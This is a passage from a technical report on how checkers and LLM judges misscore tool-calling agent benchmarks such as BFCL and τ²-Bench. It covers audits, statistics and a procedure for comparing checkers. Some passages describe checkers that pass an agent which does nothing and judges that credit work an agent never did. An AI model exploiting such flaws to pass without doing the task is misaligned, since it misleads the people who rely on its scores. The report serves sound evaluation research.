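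Those percentages correspond to 16 and 26 attempts. Identical queries return identical results, so the 16 are among the 26, and exact matching rejected the other 10 even though their results were correct. That is a false rejection rate of 38%, close to the 39% that reviewers found for DelegationBench's strict rule. With only 20 tasks, the true rate could be quite different.

Comparing results can also mark a wrong query as correct. If every method in a class happens to be public, a query for all its methods returns the same list as a query for the public ones. Narasimhan ran each query on a single project, so a wrong query that happened to return the right list would count as correct. Running the queries on a second project would catch many such cases.

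### How a state-based checker decides

Joern's queries only read data, but many tool calls change it, so a checker for tool calls also has to compare what they leave behind. In BFCL's multi-turn tasks, as Agarwal and colleagues describe them, the model makes calls and sees their results until it stops or reaches a limit of 21 calls. The checker runs the reference calls from the same starting state and compares the two outcomes. If S is the final state and R is the set of results that the calls returned, then

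verdict = 1 if S(model) = S(reference) and R(reference) ⊆ R(model), and 0 otherwise

The second condition requires every result of the reference calls to appear among the model's results too. Without it, a model that did nothing would pass on requests that only ask for information, because those requests never change the state.

Models often benefit because this method gives credit for recovering from a failed call. Agarwal and colleagues found that, depending on the model, 12–45% of correct turns included at least one failed call. The table shows how the two kinds of checker would treat some common departures from the reference. The judge's verdicts in the table are likely but not certain, because they depend on its prompt.

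| What the model does differently | State-based checker | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Omits a parameter that has the right default | accepts | probably accepts |
| Makes a failed call, then corrects it | accepts | probably accepts |
| Adds a call that only reads data | accepts | probably accepts |
| Gets the same information from another function | may reject | probably accepts |
| Words a stored message differently | rejects | probably accepts |
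| Orders 1,500 shares instead of 150 | rejects | should reject, but may miss it |
| Does nothing when the reference changes nothing | accepts if no result is required | depends on the prompt |

### Correct work that a state-based checker rejects

Bhat, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) think the checker scored some BFCL multi-turn tasks wrongly. Their paper, *Forethought*, is about a system that plans tool calls for other models. In one of their examples, a user wants to find a recent support ticket. The reference calls `get_ticket` with the ticket's number, while the model calls `get_user_tickets`, which returns all the user's tickets, including the right one.

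Bhat and colleagues attribute such rejections to a pipeline that scores exact call sequences and intermediate states, but the two conditions above are enough to explain this rejection. Neither call changes anything, so the states match. The results differ because one call returns a list containing the ticket and the other returns only the ticket.

Another user asks for a tweet that names two files and includes a hashtag. The model checks that it is logged in, then posts the tweet, but the checker rejects the result. The login check changes nothing, so it can't have caused the rejection under those rules. The tweet's text is a more likely cause. Bhat and colleagues say only that it conveys the same file names and hashtag. If the stored text differs by one character, the states differ too, so comparing states involves the same strict string matching that caused trouble in AST checkers.

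Some of the examples are debatable. In one, a user gives two city names, a travel card and an access token, and asks for a flight. The model looks up the airport codes, logs in and books the flight, while the reference only books the flight. Bhat and colleagues treat the login as required for the booking. But a user who already has an access token has presumably logged in, and logging in again may change the stored state unnecessarily.

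The verdict can also depend on when the software stops the model. The test software that Agarwal and colleagues used requires a tool call in every reply, so most models keep making calls after they have finished. GPT-5.3-chat repeatedly calls `echo`, a command that prints text, to report its answer. These calls are harmless, but an extra call that changes the state can make the model fail a turn it had already solved. Vaghasiya and colleagues found that a run can also end too early, before the model can make a call that would have corrected its mistake.

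Small error rates also add up, because a model passes a BFCL conversation only if it passes every turn. If the checker wrongly rejected 5% of correct turns at random, it would fail 23% of five-turn conversations in which the model did everything right.

### How an LLM judge decides

A judge that reads the request and a record of the run needs neither a simulated environment nor an identical final state. The audit covers two benchmarks that use judges, both built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. In MCP-Atlas, a judge checks how many of the expected claims an answer covers. In LiveMCPBench's default scorer, a model writes a list of key points for each task, and a judge grades the tested model's work against that list.

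This flexibility lets a judge accept "IL" for "Illinois" even if nobody listed it, but it also makes the standard less certain. LiveMCPBench's scorer writes new key points for every run, so it can grade the same work against a stricter list in one run than in another. People have written steps for each task, but the scorer uses them only if it fails to generate key points. Vaghasiya and colleagues also found judges that credited work the agent hadn't done, or that graded the final answer without checking the calls behind it.

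Agarwal and colleagues decided against using a language-model judge to score answers because it was inconsistent, let wrong values through, and was costly to run on nearly 1.5 million answers from eight models. They don't report its error rate, so their experience is a reason for caution with structured output but doesn't show how often judges make mistakes. A judge may do better on a written summary, where small differences in wording matter less than in a bank transfer.

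### The audit of 496 verdicts

Vaghasiya and colleagues had expert annotators read the full record of each run and decide whether the model had done the task. They settled disagreements between annotators by discussion or a further decision, then compared the experts' judgments with the benchmarks' own verdicts:

| Benchmark | Checker | Model | Tasks | Disagreements | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
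| τ²-Bench Retail | database state and required statements | Kimi-K2.6 | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | LLM judge | MiniMax-M2.7 | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| BFCL v4 | AST matching and simulated state | MiniMax-M2.7 | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | LLM judge | MiniMax-M2.7 | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |

τ²-Bench tests customer-service agents, which talk to a simulated customer and look up or change records in a database.

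The table doesn't show that either kind of checker is better. The two benchmarks with rule-based checkers have a combined disagreement rate of 16%, and the two with judges have 22%. With this many tasks, chance alone could produce that gap. The rates also differ by a factor of two between the two benchmarks in each pair, so a benchmark's design seems to matter at least as much as the kind of checker it uses.

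Disagreements can be false rejections or false acceptances, so an 18.5% disagreement rate doesn't mean that scores are 18.5 points too low. On τ²-Bench, eight disagreements were false rejections and three were false acceptances, so the benchmark understated the model's score by five tasks, or about 4.5 points.

The audit describes 50 multi-turn BFCL tasks in more detail. The checker marked 25 as failed, 20 of them for state mismatches. In some of those 20, the model skipped a required action. In others, the states differed only in punctuation or in fields unrelated to the request. Both cases get the same error label, so someone has to read the record to tell a false rejection from a real failure.

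### An answer without "1628" and a pass for doing nothing

In one of the false rejections, a user wants to cancel two flight reservations and know the total cost of any other upcoming flights. Two reservations remain, at $402 and $306. The agent makes all five expected calls, leaves the database in the expected state and reports a total of $708. It fails because the checker requires the final reply to contain the text "1628".

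According to the audit, $1,628 includes reservations that the user had asked to cancel, so the main fault is that the reference is wrong. Searching for a piece of text is also a crude test, because a reply that said "the total is not 1628" would pass.

In one false acceptance, a user asks to return two orders, and the agent transfers the user to a human without starting either return. The agent passes because it leaves the database unchanged, and the expected state is also the unchanged database.

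Vaghasiya and colleagues present this as a weakness of final-state scoring, which can reward inaction. But the agent could pass only if the reference calls don't return the orders either. Either the reference is wrong, or there was a reason to refuse the return and the transfer was acceptable. Comparing states can't show which, because a correct refusal and a failure to act leave the database in the same state.

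A checker can also fail an agent that acted correctly. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found that the reference solution conflicted with the airline's policy in nine of the 50 airline tasks in τ-Bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, for example by including a flight cancellation that the policy didn't allow. An agent that followed the policy and refused to cancel would leave the database unchanged and fail the task.

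### Twenty-three runs of LiveMCPBench

Vaghasiya and colleagues ran LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same 95 tasks and set-up. Scores ranged from 57.9% (55 tasks) to 76.8% (73 tasks), with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. With that much variation, two runs of the same model would differ by about 6 points on average.

The judge doesn't account for all of this variation. Each run repeated the whole process, so the agent's work varied as well as the key points and the verdicts, and Vaghasiya and colleagues say that their figures combine these sources. To isolate the judge's effect, they would have to save one set of runs and score it repeatedly, first with fixed key points and then with new ones each time.

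The size of the variation is still informative. Suppose every task had the same 69.4% chance of passing, independently of the others. The standard deviation between runs would then be

√(0.694 × 0.306 / 95) = 4.7 points

The 4.7 points would be smaller if some tasks were reliably easy and others reliably hard, as in most benchmarks. The observed 5.4 points is slightly higher, although with only 23 runs, the difference could be due to chance. Either the outcome of many tasks was close to a coin toss, or something affected whole runs at once, such as a tool that was unavailable for a day.

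Changes in live tools are a plausible third source of variation, alongside the agent and the judge. *UniACE* reports that Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 24.5% on BFCL's web-search tasks with live web access and 59.0% with saved copies of the pages. Some live pages had disappeared or blocked automated visitors. The saved copies were also cleaner, so part of the gap may come from more readable text.

For comparison, Agarwal and colleagues repeated an earlier version of their experiment 20 times with fixed scoring rules, and 78–90% of each model's outcomes never changed. Their tasks were mostly single steps without live tools, so the judge may not be why LiveMCPBench is less stable. LiveMCPBench's default judge is a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, rather than the stronger one its paper recommends. A stronger judge and a permanent list of key points might make the scores steadier.

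### How far to trust the audit

The audit tested one model on each benchmark, and it used a different model for τ²-Bench than for the other three. Another model might word its messages differently or reach the same result by other routes, which could trigger more or fewer errors. The gap between 9.8% on τ²-Bench and 20.0% on BFCL could partly reflect the difference between Kimi-K2.6 and MiniMax-M2.7.

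The audit covers all 95 tasks in the LiveMCPBench set-up but only 200 of the 5,106 tasks in BFCL V4, or about 4%. Multi-turn tasks can go wrong in more ways than single calls, so the 20% rate is an estimate for BFCL as a whole only if the 200 tasks have the same mix of tasks as the full benchmark.

The audit lists the "1628" example under τ²-Bench Retail, but the example concerns flights, and τ²-Bench has a separate airline section. Either the 112 retail tasks include some airline ones, or the example comes from outside the sample. The mismatch doesn't affect the point about wrong references, but it casts some doubt on how carefully the audit's cases were sorted.

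Vaghasiya and colleagues also have their own alternative to promote, a benchmark called Tool-Veritas. It checks outcomes with fixed rules wherever possible and uses a judge only for qualities that rules can't capture. On 70 tasks with six models, its verdicts agreed with an expert's in 401 of 420 cases (95.5%), and the other 19 were false rejections.

That is a good result for the design but a weak comparison with the other four benchmarks. The same team wrote the tasks and the checker, so it could avoid requests that the checker's rules would handle badly. The tasks and most of the models also differ from those in the audit, and the paper says that its figures are not a controlled ranking of benchmarks. Even on these tasks, the checker's errors were uneven across models. Tool-Veritas agreed with the expert on all 70 of Sonnet 4.6's runs but wrongly failed six of GPT-4o mini's, lowering that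 model's score by 8.6 points.

### Whether the Forethought corrections are independent

Bhat and colleagues seem to confirm the audit's finding on BFCL. After humans reviewed failed cases, the BFCL v4 scores of models using Forethought rose by 14.5 to 26 points, a range that includes the audit's 20%.

The two papers are not independent. Three of the four people who wrote *Forethought* also worked on the audit, and *Forethought* cites the audit as the source of its concerns about BFCL. *Forethought* reports three annotators and about 89 hours of work, the same hours as the audit. Bhat and colleagues say nobody has independently checked the corrected labels, and they don't claim the annotators were independent of the system's development. The agreement between the papers may therefore come from the same people applying the same standard, perhaps to some of the same cases.

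The published scores also suggest that the annotators had little time for each case. The scores are all multiples of half a point, which fits a set of 200 tasks. If there were 200, the 20 combinations of model and method in the comparison failed about 1,740 BFCL v4 cases in total. Reviewing all of them in 89 hours would allow about three minutes per case, even if only one annotator reviewed each case and no time went to the other benchmarks, whereas the audit spent nearly 11 minutes per task.

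The corrections favoured Forethought as well. Five models appear both with and without it:

| | Failed cases | Changed to a pass | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Forethought | 310 | 197 | 64% |
| Without Forethought | 444 | 114 | 26% |

There may be an innocent explanation. Forethought adds set-up steps, such as looking up airport codes, and a state-based checker might wrongly reject its answers more often because of them. But annotators who knew which system they were reviewing could also have been more generous to their own system. Bhat and colleagues treat the automatic scores as their main result and say that their claims don't depend on the annotators' review. The automatic scores are the better evidence until someone outside the team repeats the review without knowing which system produced each answer.

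### A separate audit of τ-Bench

Kirgis and colleagues, a separate group that includes researchers from Princeton and the UK's AI Security Institute, provide better support for the general finding. They found problems in half of the 50 airline tasks. Besides the nine policy conflicts, eight tasks had ambiguous instructions and eight had database or grading errors. Two of the grading errors were type errors that made the checker reject correct actions, much like the type faults in BFCL's AST checker.

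They measured the effect with pass^5, the share of tasks that an agent would be expected to pass five times out of five. The average over 13 models was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones, so the average on the 25 flawed tasks must have been 2 × 20.8 − 40.0 = 1.6%. That average is so low partly because the researchers began their search with tasks that nearly every agent failed. Tasks that pass bad work would have been harder to find this way.

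Kirgis and colleagues learned only after finishing their review that a team at Amazon had already checked the same 50 tasks. The two teams disagreed on nine of them, or 18%. This shows that experts make errors too, although here they were judging whether a task was flawed, not whether an agent had passed it. In some of the 92 disagreements in the larger audit, another expert might have reached the same verdict as the checker.

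Language models were less reliable reviewers than people. Kirgis and colleagues gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the records of failed runs and asked whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault. GPT-5 blamed the benchmark in 35 tasks, and the human reviewers agreed on 23 of them. Sonnet 4.5 blamed it in 33, and the reviewers agreed on 24. The models' errors were mostly cases where they blamed the benchmark for the agent's mistake. GPT-5 missed only two of the 25 flawed tasks and Sonnet 4.5 missed one, so the models are useful for finding tasks that may be flawed.

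Some of these faults are absent from newer versions of the tasks. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page lists a clean subset of 26 airline tasks, which excludes those with wrong answers, policy conflicts or unclear instructions. Sierra, which created τ-Bench, has since added many fixes from users to the airline, retail and telecom tasks. An error rate measured on the older tasks may therefore be too high for the current ones.

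## How to detect a checker artefact by comparing checkers

In the audit by Vaghasiya and colleagues, experts spent nearly 11 minutes on each task, and few developers have time to review a whole benchmark that way. Scoring saved answers with a second checker takes almost no time and shows which answers people need to read. None of the seven steps below needs new model output once the answers are saved.

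### The MMLU discrepancy of 2023

The best-known precedent concerns MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored well below the figures in their own paper. Hugging Face, the company behind the leaderboard, ran three scoring programs on the same models and published the results in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* Four of the eight models show the pattern:

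| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

The original code checked which of the four letters the model assigned the highest probability. HELM, from Stanford, required the model to produce the correct letter as text. The Harness, from the non-profit EleutherAI, compared the probabilities of the four complete answers. With the Harness, LLaMA-65B scored about 15 points lower than with the original code, and GPT-NeoX-20B scored about 7 points higher.

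These figures can't show how much of the difference came from scoring, because the programs also worded their prompts differently. The Harness, for example, left out the line naming the subject and added the word "Choices".

Contributors soon changed the Harness to match the original code. In 2024, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* published results with standardised prompts, along with every raw prompt and prediction. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes a similar problem in the leaderboard's mathematics test, where the checker looked for the answer in one fixed sentence and treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different. When Hugging Face replaced the checker and re-evaluated all 3,751 models, scores rose by 4.66 points on average. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled. Those for DeepSeek models almost tripled,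 because these models usually put the answer in a LaTeX box that the old checker couldn't parse.

### 1. Save the raw outputs

The developer should save each response before a parser changes it. Running the model again for the second checker would mix chance differences between answers with differences between checkers. Chen, Chen and Kong avoided this by keeping the items, prompts and raw outputs fixed while changing the scorer.

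The developer also needs the schemas, the references, the conversion script and the exact version of each checker. Vaghasiya and colleagues built Harness Lab, a tool that stores raw outputs and logs, and pins the versions of code and data. It keeps human verdicts separate from official ones, so nobody can later mistake a correction for the original score.

Saved text isn't always enough to rescore answers with another checker. Two of the three MMLU programs compared probabilities, and a state-based checker needs the starting state to replay the calls. Replaying can work well. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) put recorded τ-bench conversations through the official scorer without calling a model. A successful conversation scored 1, while altered copies with a wrong database entry or a wrong answer scored 0.

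### 2. Score the reference answers

Next, the developer submits every reference answer as if a model had written it, and all of them should pass. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for multi-stage data analysis, for example, requires every reference solution to score 1.000 and an agent that does nothing to score 0.000.

If a benchmark's reference answers score below 100% on its own checker, this points to a fault in the checker, the conversion or the set-up. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran this test on existing benchmarks in *Veritas*, a paper on generating checkers automatically. They gave MCP-Atlas's LLM judge the expected claims word for word, and it marked all of them as fulfilled on only 475 of 500 tasks. On Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line work, the reference solution failed on 22 of 66 tasks and produced no verdict on 10 more. The researchers attributed these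 results to their own set-up and excluded the tasks, because a solution that doesn't run properly can't be used to test the checker.

If a dataset has been converted, the submitted call should come from the original data, because a call taken from the converted file can contain the same mistake as the reference and pass. In the earlier `find_common_elements` example, the reference had apparently lost its outer brackets. A script that took the first alternative from the converted file would submit only the first list, `[1,2,3,4,5]`, and BFCL's checker would accept it. The original call, with all three lists, would fail and expose the mistake. The submission should also go through the same parser as the model's answers, since the parser can introduce errors.

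This test would reveal the faults behind three of the seven rejected calls that Agarwal and colleagues describe: the login details, the lists of numbers and the list of course grades. The other four faults appear only when an answer differs from the reference. A checker with a perfect score therefore accepts one way of writing each answer but may reject every other way.

### 3. Edit the reference answers

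The developer makes small changes to the reference calls to find those faults. A harmless edit should leave the verdict at "right", and a harmful one should change it to "wrong". The table shows five edits to calls like those discussed earlier. The last two columns follow from the checkers' rules.

| Edit | Correct verdict | BFCL's checker | Repaired checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse two search keywords | right | wrong | right |
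| Omit `page=0`, the documented default | right | wrong, unless the reference allows it | right |
| Change 150 shares to 1,500 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Swap two stops on a route | wrong | wrong | right |
| Change "15 June" to "16 June" | wrong | wrong | probably right |

BFCL's checker misjudges some harmless edits and the repaired checker misjudges some harmful ones, so a test with only one kind of edit would show no errors for one of them.

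Zhang, Motaali and colleagues ran five prepared answers for each of 400 BFCL items through BFCL's AST checker. One was the correct call, and the others had a corrupted value, invented content, wrong names or empty arguments. The checker gave the right verdict on all 2,000, which is good evidence that it doesn't falsely accept these kinds of errors on BFCL's own data. But none of the five was a correct call written in a different way, so exact string matching would have done just as well, and the result is no evidence about false rejections.

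Harmful edits revealed more on ComtradeBench, a benchmark in which agents collect trade records. Its scorer gave a set of invented records 0.987, the same score as the correct records, because it checked the submission's form but not its values.

If a checker has a numerical tolerance, the edits should fall just inside and just outside it. The prompt for MCP-Atlas's judge allows numbers to be off by 5%. When Zhang, Bai and colleagues changed values by 4%, the judge wrongly failed the edited answers on 100 of 500 tasks, and when they changed values by 6%, it wrongly passed the edited answers on 40. On 72 tasks, it gave different verdicts for identical input, even at temperature 0. An LLM judge should therefore score each edited answer several times, so that the developer can distinguish the effect of an edit from random variation in the verdicts.

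A person has to read the edited answers that get unexpected verdicts, because an edit that looks harmful may leave the answer correct. Zhang, Bai and colleagues shortened or damaged Terminal-Bench's reference solutions, and the official tests still accepted 44 of the 133 altered versions. When the researchers read those 44, they found that 34 still met every requirement of the task and 10 showed a real gap in the tests.

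The edits can also leave some of the checker's rules untested. One way to check for this is to delete a rule from the checker and score all the edited answers again. If no verdict changes, none of the edits tests that rule.

Edit tests can also show whether a checker is too strict or too lenient. On 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-Bench, the official checker accepted every harmless variant that Zhang, Bai and colleagues tried, such as an extra call that only reads data. It erred only by accepting wrong answers. On 33 tasks, it accepted at least one answer with a missing step or a slightly wrong argument, and it rejected only 53% of such answers on average. On 23 other tasks, an agent that did nothing got full marks. Making this checker more tolerant, as Agarwal and colleagues did with BFCL's, wouldn't fix any of these errors.

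### Paired tests in VeriEvolve

The most informative edits come in pairs that differ in only one respect, such as an order for 150 shares and the same order for 1,500. If the checker accepts one and rejects the other, the number of shares must be the reason.

*VeriEvolve* (Li, Yuksel and colleagues, 2026) used such pairs to repair checkers for agents that work with files and databases. The system first writes a checker for each task and prepares examples of correct and incorrect final states. On 30 file tasks, the new checkers agreed with the benchmark's own checker on all 141 prepared states. Of the 122 states that agents later produced, they agreed on 113 (93%), with three false acceptances and six false rejections.

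The drop from 100% suggests that tests can miss a checker's errors when both come from the same source. Claude wrote both the checkers and the prepared states, so anything it overlooked in a checker could also be missing from the tests. Even the 93% may not be typical, because the researchers kept only the states that the new checkers ranked highest in each round.

One false acceptance came from a task in which the agent had to copy a folder structure and put a placeholder file in each empty folder. The checker looked in only five of the eight folders. The system compared the faulty copy with a correct one and created six paired test cases by adding or removing only one fault at a time. These test cases led to a three-line repair.

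The system adopted a repair only if the repair also preserved every earlier verdict. This rule blocked two of the six repairs attempted across the three tasks with false acceptances. The system eventually fixed all three tasks.

These results support using paired tests to confirm that a known fault is gone, but they don't show that the repaired checker has no other faults. In a separate development run on the folder task, a repaired checker still accepted a copy with 11 placeholder files that shouldn't have been there.

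The benchmark's own checker, rather than the pairs, found the original faults. Li and colleagues considered a substitute for that checker that flags any accepted result that differs from a stronger agent's accepted result. It would have caught all three false acceptances but also flagged 10 of 18 correct results. A developer without a trusted checker needs people to read some of the answers.

### 4. Score the answers with two checkers

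The developer now scores the saved answers with both checkers and fills in a separate two-by-two table for each dataset, because a pooled table could hide a serious fault in a small dataset.

The checkers should be as different as possible, because two versions of the same program share most of their rules. Exact string matching is too strict to be the main checker, but it is a useful addition. If another checker rejects an answer that is identical to the reference, something is wrong with the scoring, and nobody has to read the answer to know it.

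The following example is invented. A developer converts a dataset of 2,000 single-turn requests to BFCL's format, saves one model's answers, and scores them with the original checker and a repaired version:

| | Repaired: right | Repaired: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: right | 900 | 20 | 920 |
| Original: wrong | 700 | 380 | 1,080 |
| Total | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |

The model's accuracy is 46% under the original checker and 80% under the repaired one.

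The 20 answers that only the original checker accepts are worth reading closely. A more tolerant checker should accept nearly everything a strict one does, so each of these is either a false acceptance the repair removed or a new fault it introduced. Agarwal and colleagues found 470 such answers across their five datasets, which one person could read in about eight hours at a minute each.

### A paired test for the difference

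McNemar's test estimates whether chance could explain the difference between the two accuracies. It uses only the answers on which the checkers disagree. Let b be the number that only the repaired checker accepts and c the number that only the original accepts. If neither checker tended to accept more answers than the other, each disagreement would be like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one is

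p = 2 × P(X ≤ min(b, c)), where X ~ Binomial(b + c, ½)

Li and colleagues applied the test to their agents' results before and after improvement. One agent gained 12 tasks and lost none, so p = 2 × (½)¹² = 0.0005, and the change is very unlikely to be due to chance. The other gained three and lost none, which gives p = 2 × (½)³ = 0.25 and could easily be luck.

For larger counts, a good approximation is z = (b − c) / √(b + c), where a value above about 2 is unlikely to arise by chance. In the invented example, z = 680 / √720 ≈ 25.

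Agarwal and colleagues report the counts needed to run the test on their data:

| Dataset | Only repaired checker accepts (b) | Only BFCL's checker accepts (c) |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL single-turn | 67 | 6 |
| Hermes | 2,531 | 139 |
| Glaive | 37,277 | 2 |
| xLAM-60K | 39,302 | 323 |
| CONFETTI | 269 | 0 |

Even on BFCL's own items, where the accuracies differ by only 2.6 points, p is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, so the two sets of rules differ consistently. The test doesn't show which rules are better, and with tens of thousands of answers it would detect differences too small to matter.

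The test also assumes that the answers are independent, which isn't true for Glaive because many of its records repeat the same conversation. A developer can account for this by repeatedly drawing random sets of whole conversations and measuring how much the gap varies.

### 5. Have people judge a sample from every cell

Next, people judge a random sample of answers from all four cells of the table. They should work from the request and the schema, without knowing what either checker decided. If they start from the reference answer, they may not notice when the reference answer is wrong. Two people should judge each answer independently, so that the developer can see how often they disagree.

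Reading only the answers on which the checkers disagree saves time, but it can bias the results because it treats every shared verdict as correct, including the ones that both checkers got wrong. Medical researchers have used the same shortcut to evaluate diagnostic tests, calling it discrepancy analysis or discrepant resolution. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, describes it as typically not recommended because it gives biased estimates. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* has an appendix on its problems.

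Similarly, reading only runs that benchmarks marked as failed can reveal false rejections but not false acceptances. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reviewed 150 such runs and acknowledges this limitation.

In the invented example, the developer has people judge 100 answers from each of the three large cells and all 20 from the small one:

| Cell | Answers | Judged | Judged correct | Estimated number correct |
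|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 900 | 100 | 98 | 882 |
| Only repaired accepts | 700 | 100 | 90 | 630 |
| Only original accepts | 20 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Both reject | 380 | 100 | 10 | 38 |
| Total | 2,000 | 320 | 203 | 1,555 |

The corrected accuracy is 1,555 / 2,000 = 77.75%. Dividing 203 by 320 would give 63%, which is wrong because the sample contains too few answers from the large cells and too many from the small one. In general, if cell h contains N_h of the N answers, and people find that a share p_h of the n_h answers they judge is correct, then

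corrected accuracy = Σ (N_h / N) × p_h

The standard error, which measures the uncertainty from judging only a sample, is

SE = √( Σ (N_h / N)² × (1 − n_h / N_h) × p_h(1 − p_h) / n_h )

The factor (1 − n_h / N_h) is zero for a cell in which people judged every answer, because no uncertainty remains about that cell. Here, the SE is 1.24 points, so the 95% range is 77.75 ± 2.4, or about 75.3% to 80.2%.

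This range applies to the model's accuracy on these 2,000 requests. For its accuracy on new requests from the same source, the range widens to about ±3.0 points because chance in which requests are chosen adds uncertainty.

The original checker's score of 46% is far below the range, so it is clearly too low. The repaired checker's 80% is about two points above the estimate but inside the range, so this sample can't show that it is too high.

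Another 100 judgments would be most useful on the 700 answers that only the repaired checker accepts, because that cell contributes about 60% of the variance. If the share judged correct stayed the same, the range would shrink from ±2.4 to ±1.9 points. The formula gives zero uncertainty for a sample with no errors, so such a sample needs separate treatment. If people judge 100 answers from a large cell and find all of them correct, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%.

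The same judgments give each checker's error rates, r and w in the earlier formula:

| | Original checker | Repaired checker |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers rejected (r) | 668 of 1,555 (43%) | 43 of 1,555 (2.8%) |
| Wrong answers accepted (w) | 33 of 445 (7.4%) | 88 of 445 (20%) |

The repair removed most of the false rejections but more than doubled the false acceptances. A developer who had judged only the answers on which the two checkers disagreed would have estimated the repaired checker's false rejection rate at 0.3% instead of 2.8%, because the original checker also rejects nearly all the correct answers that the repaired one rejects.

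Judging only disagreements can work if reliable information about the other cases comes from elsewhere. *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation* compares two versions of a diagnostic model using human review of only 307 of 4,302 cases. It estimates that the new version correctly clears 87.5% of negative cases, close to the 88.9% found in a separate validation. But its 95% range is wider (83.9–92.0% instead of 86.2–91.2%) because many of the method's other inputs were uncertain. A developer with a newly converted dataset rarely has the inputs this method needs.

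Human judgments and edit tests complement each other. *Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (2026), which evaluates LLM judges of software diagrams, found that a judge can do well on one and badly on the other. Edit tests reveal even rare faults if someone thought to test for them, while human judgments of a random sample can reveal faults that nobody expected if they are common enough to appear in it.

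### 6. Switch repairs on one at a time

The developer can then sort the disagreements by the rule that caused them, starting with the checker's error messages. If many answers fail with the same message, the checker may well be at fault. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study of agents that rebuild old software, found 28 faults in its own checkers. The researchers had at first blamed the model for all but one. Three of their investigations began with a search for similar failures.

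Error messages give only a rough count, so the developer should also add each repair by itself to the original checker and rescore the saved answers.

Some calls have two faults and pass only when both repairs are on. In the invented example, suppose that the 700 answers that only the repaired checker accepts divide into 400 with an unknown type name, 100 with an omitted default, and 200 with both. Adding and removing the repairs gives different counts:

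| Repair | Answers gained by adding it to the original checker | Answers lost by removing it from the repaired checker |
|---|---|---|
| Type names | 400 | 600 |
| Defaults | 100 | 300 |
| Sum | 500 | 900 |

Neither column adds up to 700. Each repair's count rises by 200 from the first column to the second, so the two faults overlap on 200 answers. With more than two repairs, the developer would need to test more combinations to find the overlaps.

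After each repair, the developer should rescore the edited references from step 3 to make sure the repair doesn't let wrong calls through. This is easier when each repair is narrow. Chen, Chen and Kong's renaming step, for example, leaves the key `"function_call"` alone because it belongs to a different structure.

### 7. Report both scores and the disagreements

The report should give both accuracies, the four counts for each dataset, and the exact version of each checker, so that a reader can rerun the comparison and repeat the paired test. In the invented example, the developer would report 46.0% under the original checker and 80.0% under the repaired one, with counts of 900, 700, 20 and 380 answers. The developer would then give the corrected accuracy, 77.8% (75.3–80.2%), and the number of human judgments it is based on.

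The name of a benchmark or checker isn't enough to identify what produced a score. In 2023, "MMLU" could refer to any of three programs, so Hugging Face listed the exact code version of each one it compared. For function calling, the version of the conversion script matters just as much.

### What the comparison can't show

If both checkers make the same mistake, they agree, and the table doesn't show the mistake. This happens when the reference is wrong, as in the earlier example with the checking account number. That reference also passes when the developer submits it in step 2. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes a related problem in benchmarks where an agent must apply written rules. An error in the code that generates the references can also affect the replay that is supposed to confirm them.

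*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* found that reference outputs and grading formulas can also share assumptions, so the researchers added a test that solves every case exactly as the instructions say and measures the remaining error. For tool calls, the equivalent is the earlier test for wrong references, in which people write the call themselves. The sample of calls that both checkers reject is the procedure's main protection against shared mistakes, but it works only if the judges don't make the same mistakes.

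A checker can give similar scores across datasets and still be unsound. One that accepted every answer would report 100% on all of them. *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark for generated checkers, deals with this by measuring performance on correct and incorrect answers separately and scoring a checker zero if it always accepts or always rejects. A simple measure, 1 − r − w, is also zero for such checkers. In the invented example, it is 0.50 for the original checker and 0.77 for the repaired one.

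A checker that gives similar scores on two datasets can hide a real difference in the model's accuracy. Suppose a model is right on 90% of an easy dataset and 70% of a hard one. If the checker rejects a ninth of the correct answers on the easy dataset and accepts a third of the wrong answers on the hard one, it reports 80% for both. A repair that brings scores closer together may therefore make them less accurate. The developer can learn how far apart the scores should be only from accuracies corrected with human judgments on each dataset.

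The counts also apply only to the model whose answers the developer saved, because models differ in how often they trigger each fault. Before using the checker to compare models, the developer should fill in a separate table for each model and have people judge a sample of that model's answers.

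## Effects on model rankings, and differences that remain after repair

A developer choosing between models usually cares more about their ranking than their exact scores. A biased checker can lower every score without changing the ranking, or it can reverse the ranking, depending mainly on whether it rejects the same share of each model's correct answers.

### How false rejections affect the order

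Suppose model A is right on 90% of 500 requests and model B on 80%, and the checker never accepts a wrong answer.

| Model | True accuracy | Score if the checker rejects half of both models' correct answers | Score if it rejects 30% of A's and 10% of B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 45% | 63% |
| B | 80% | 40% | 72% |

With equal rejection rates, A stays ahead but its lead shrinks from 10 points to 5. In general, if two models share a false rejection rate r and a false acceptance rate w, then

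measured gap = true gap × (1 − r − w)

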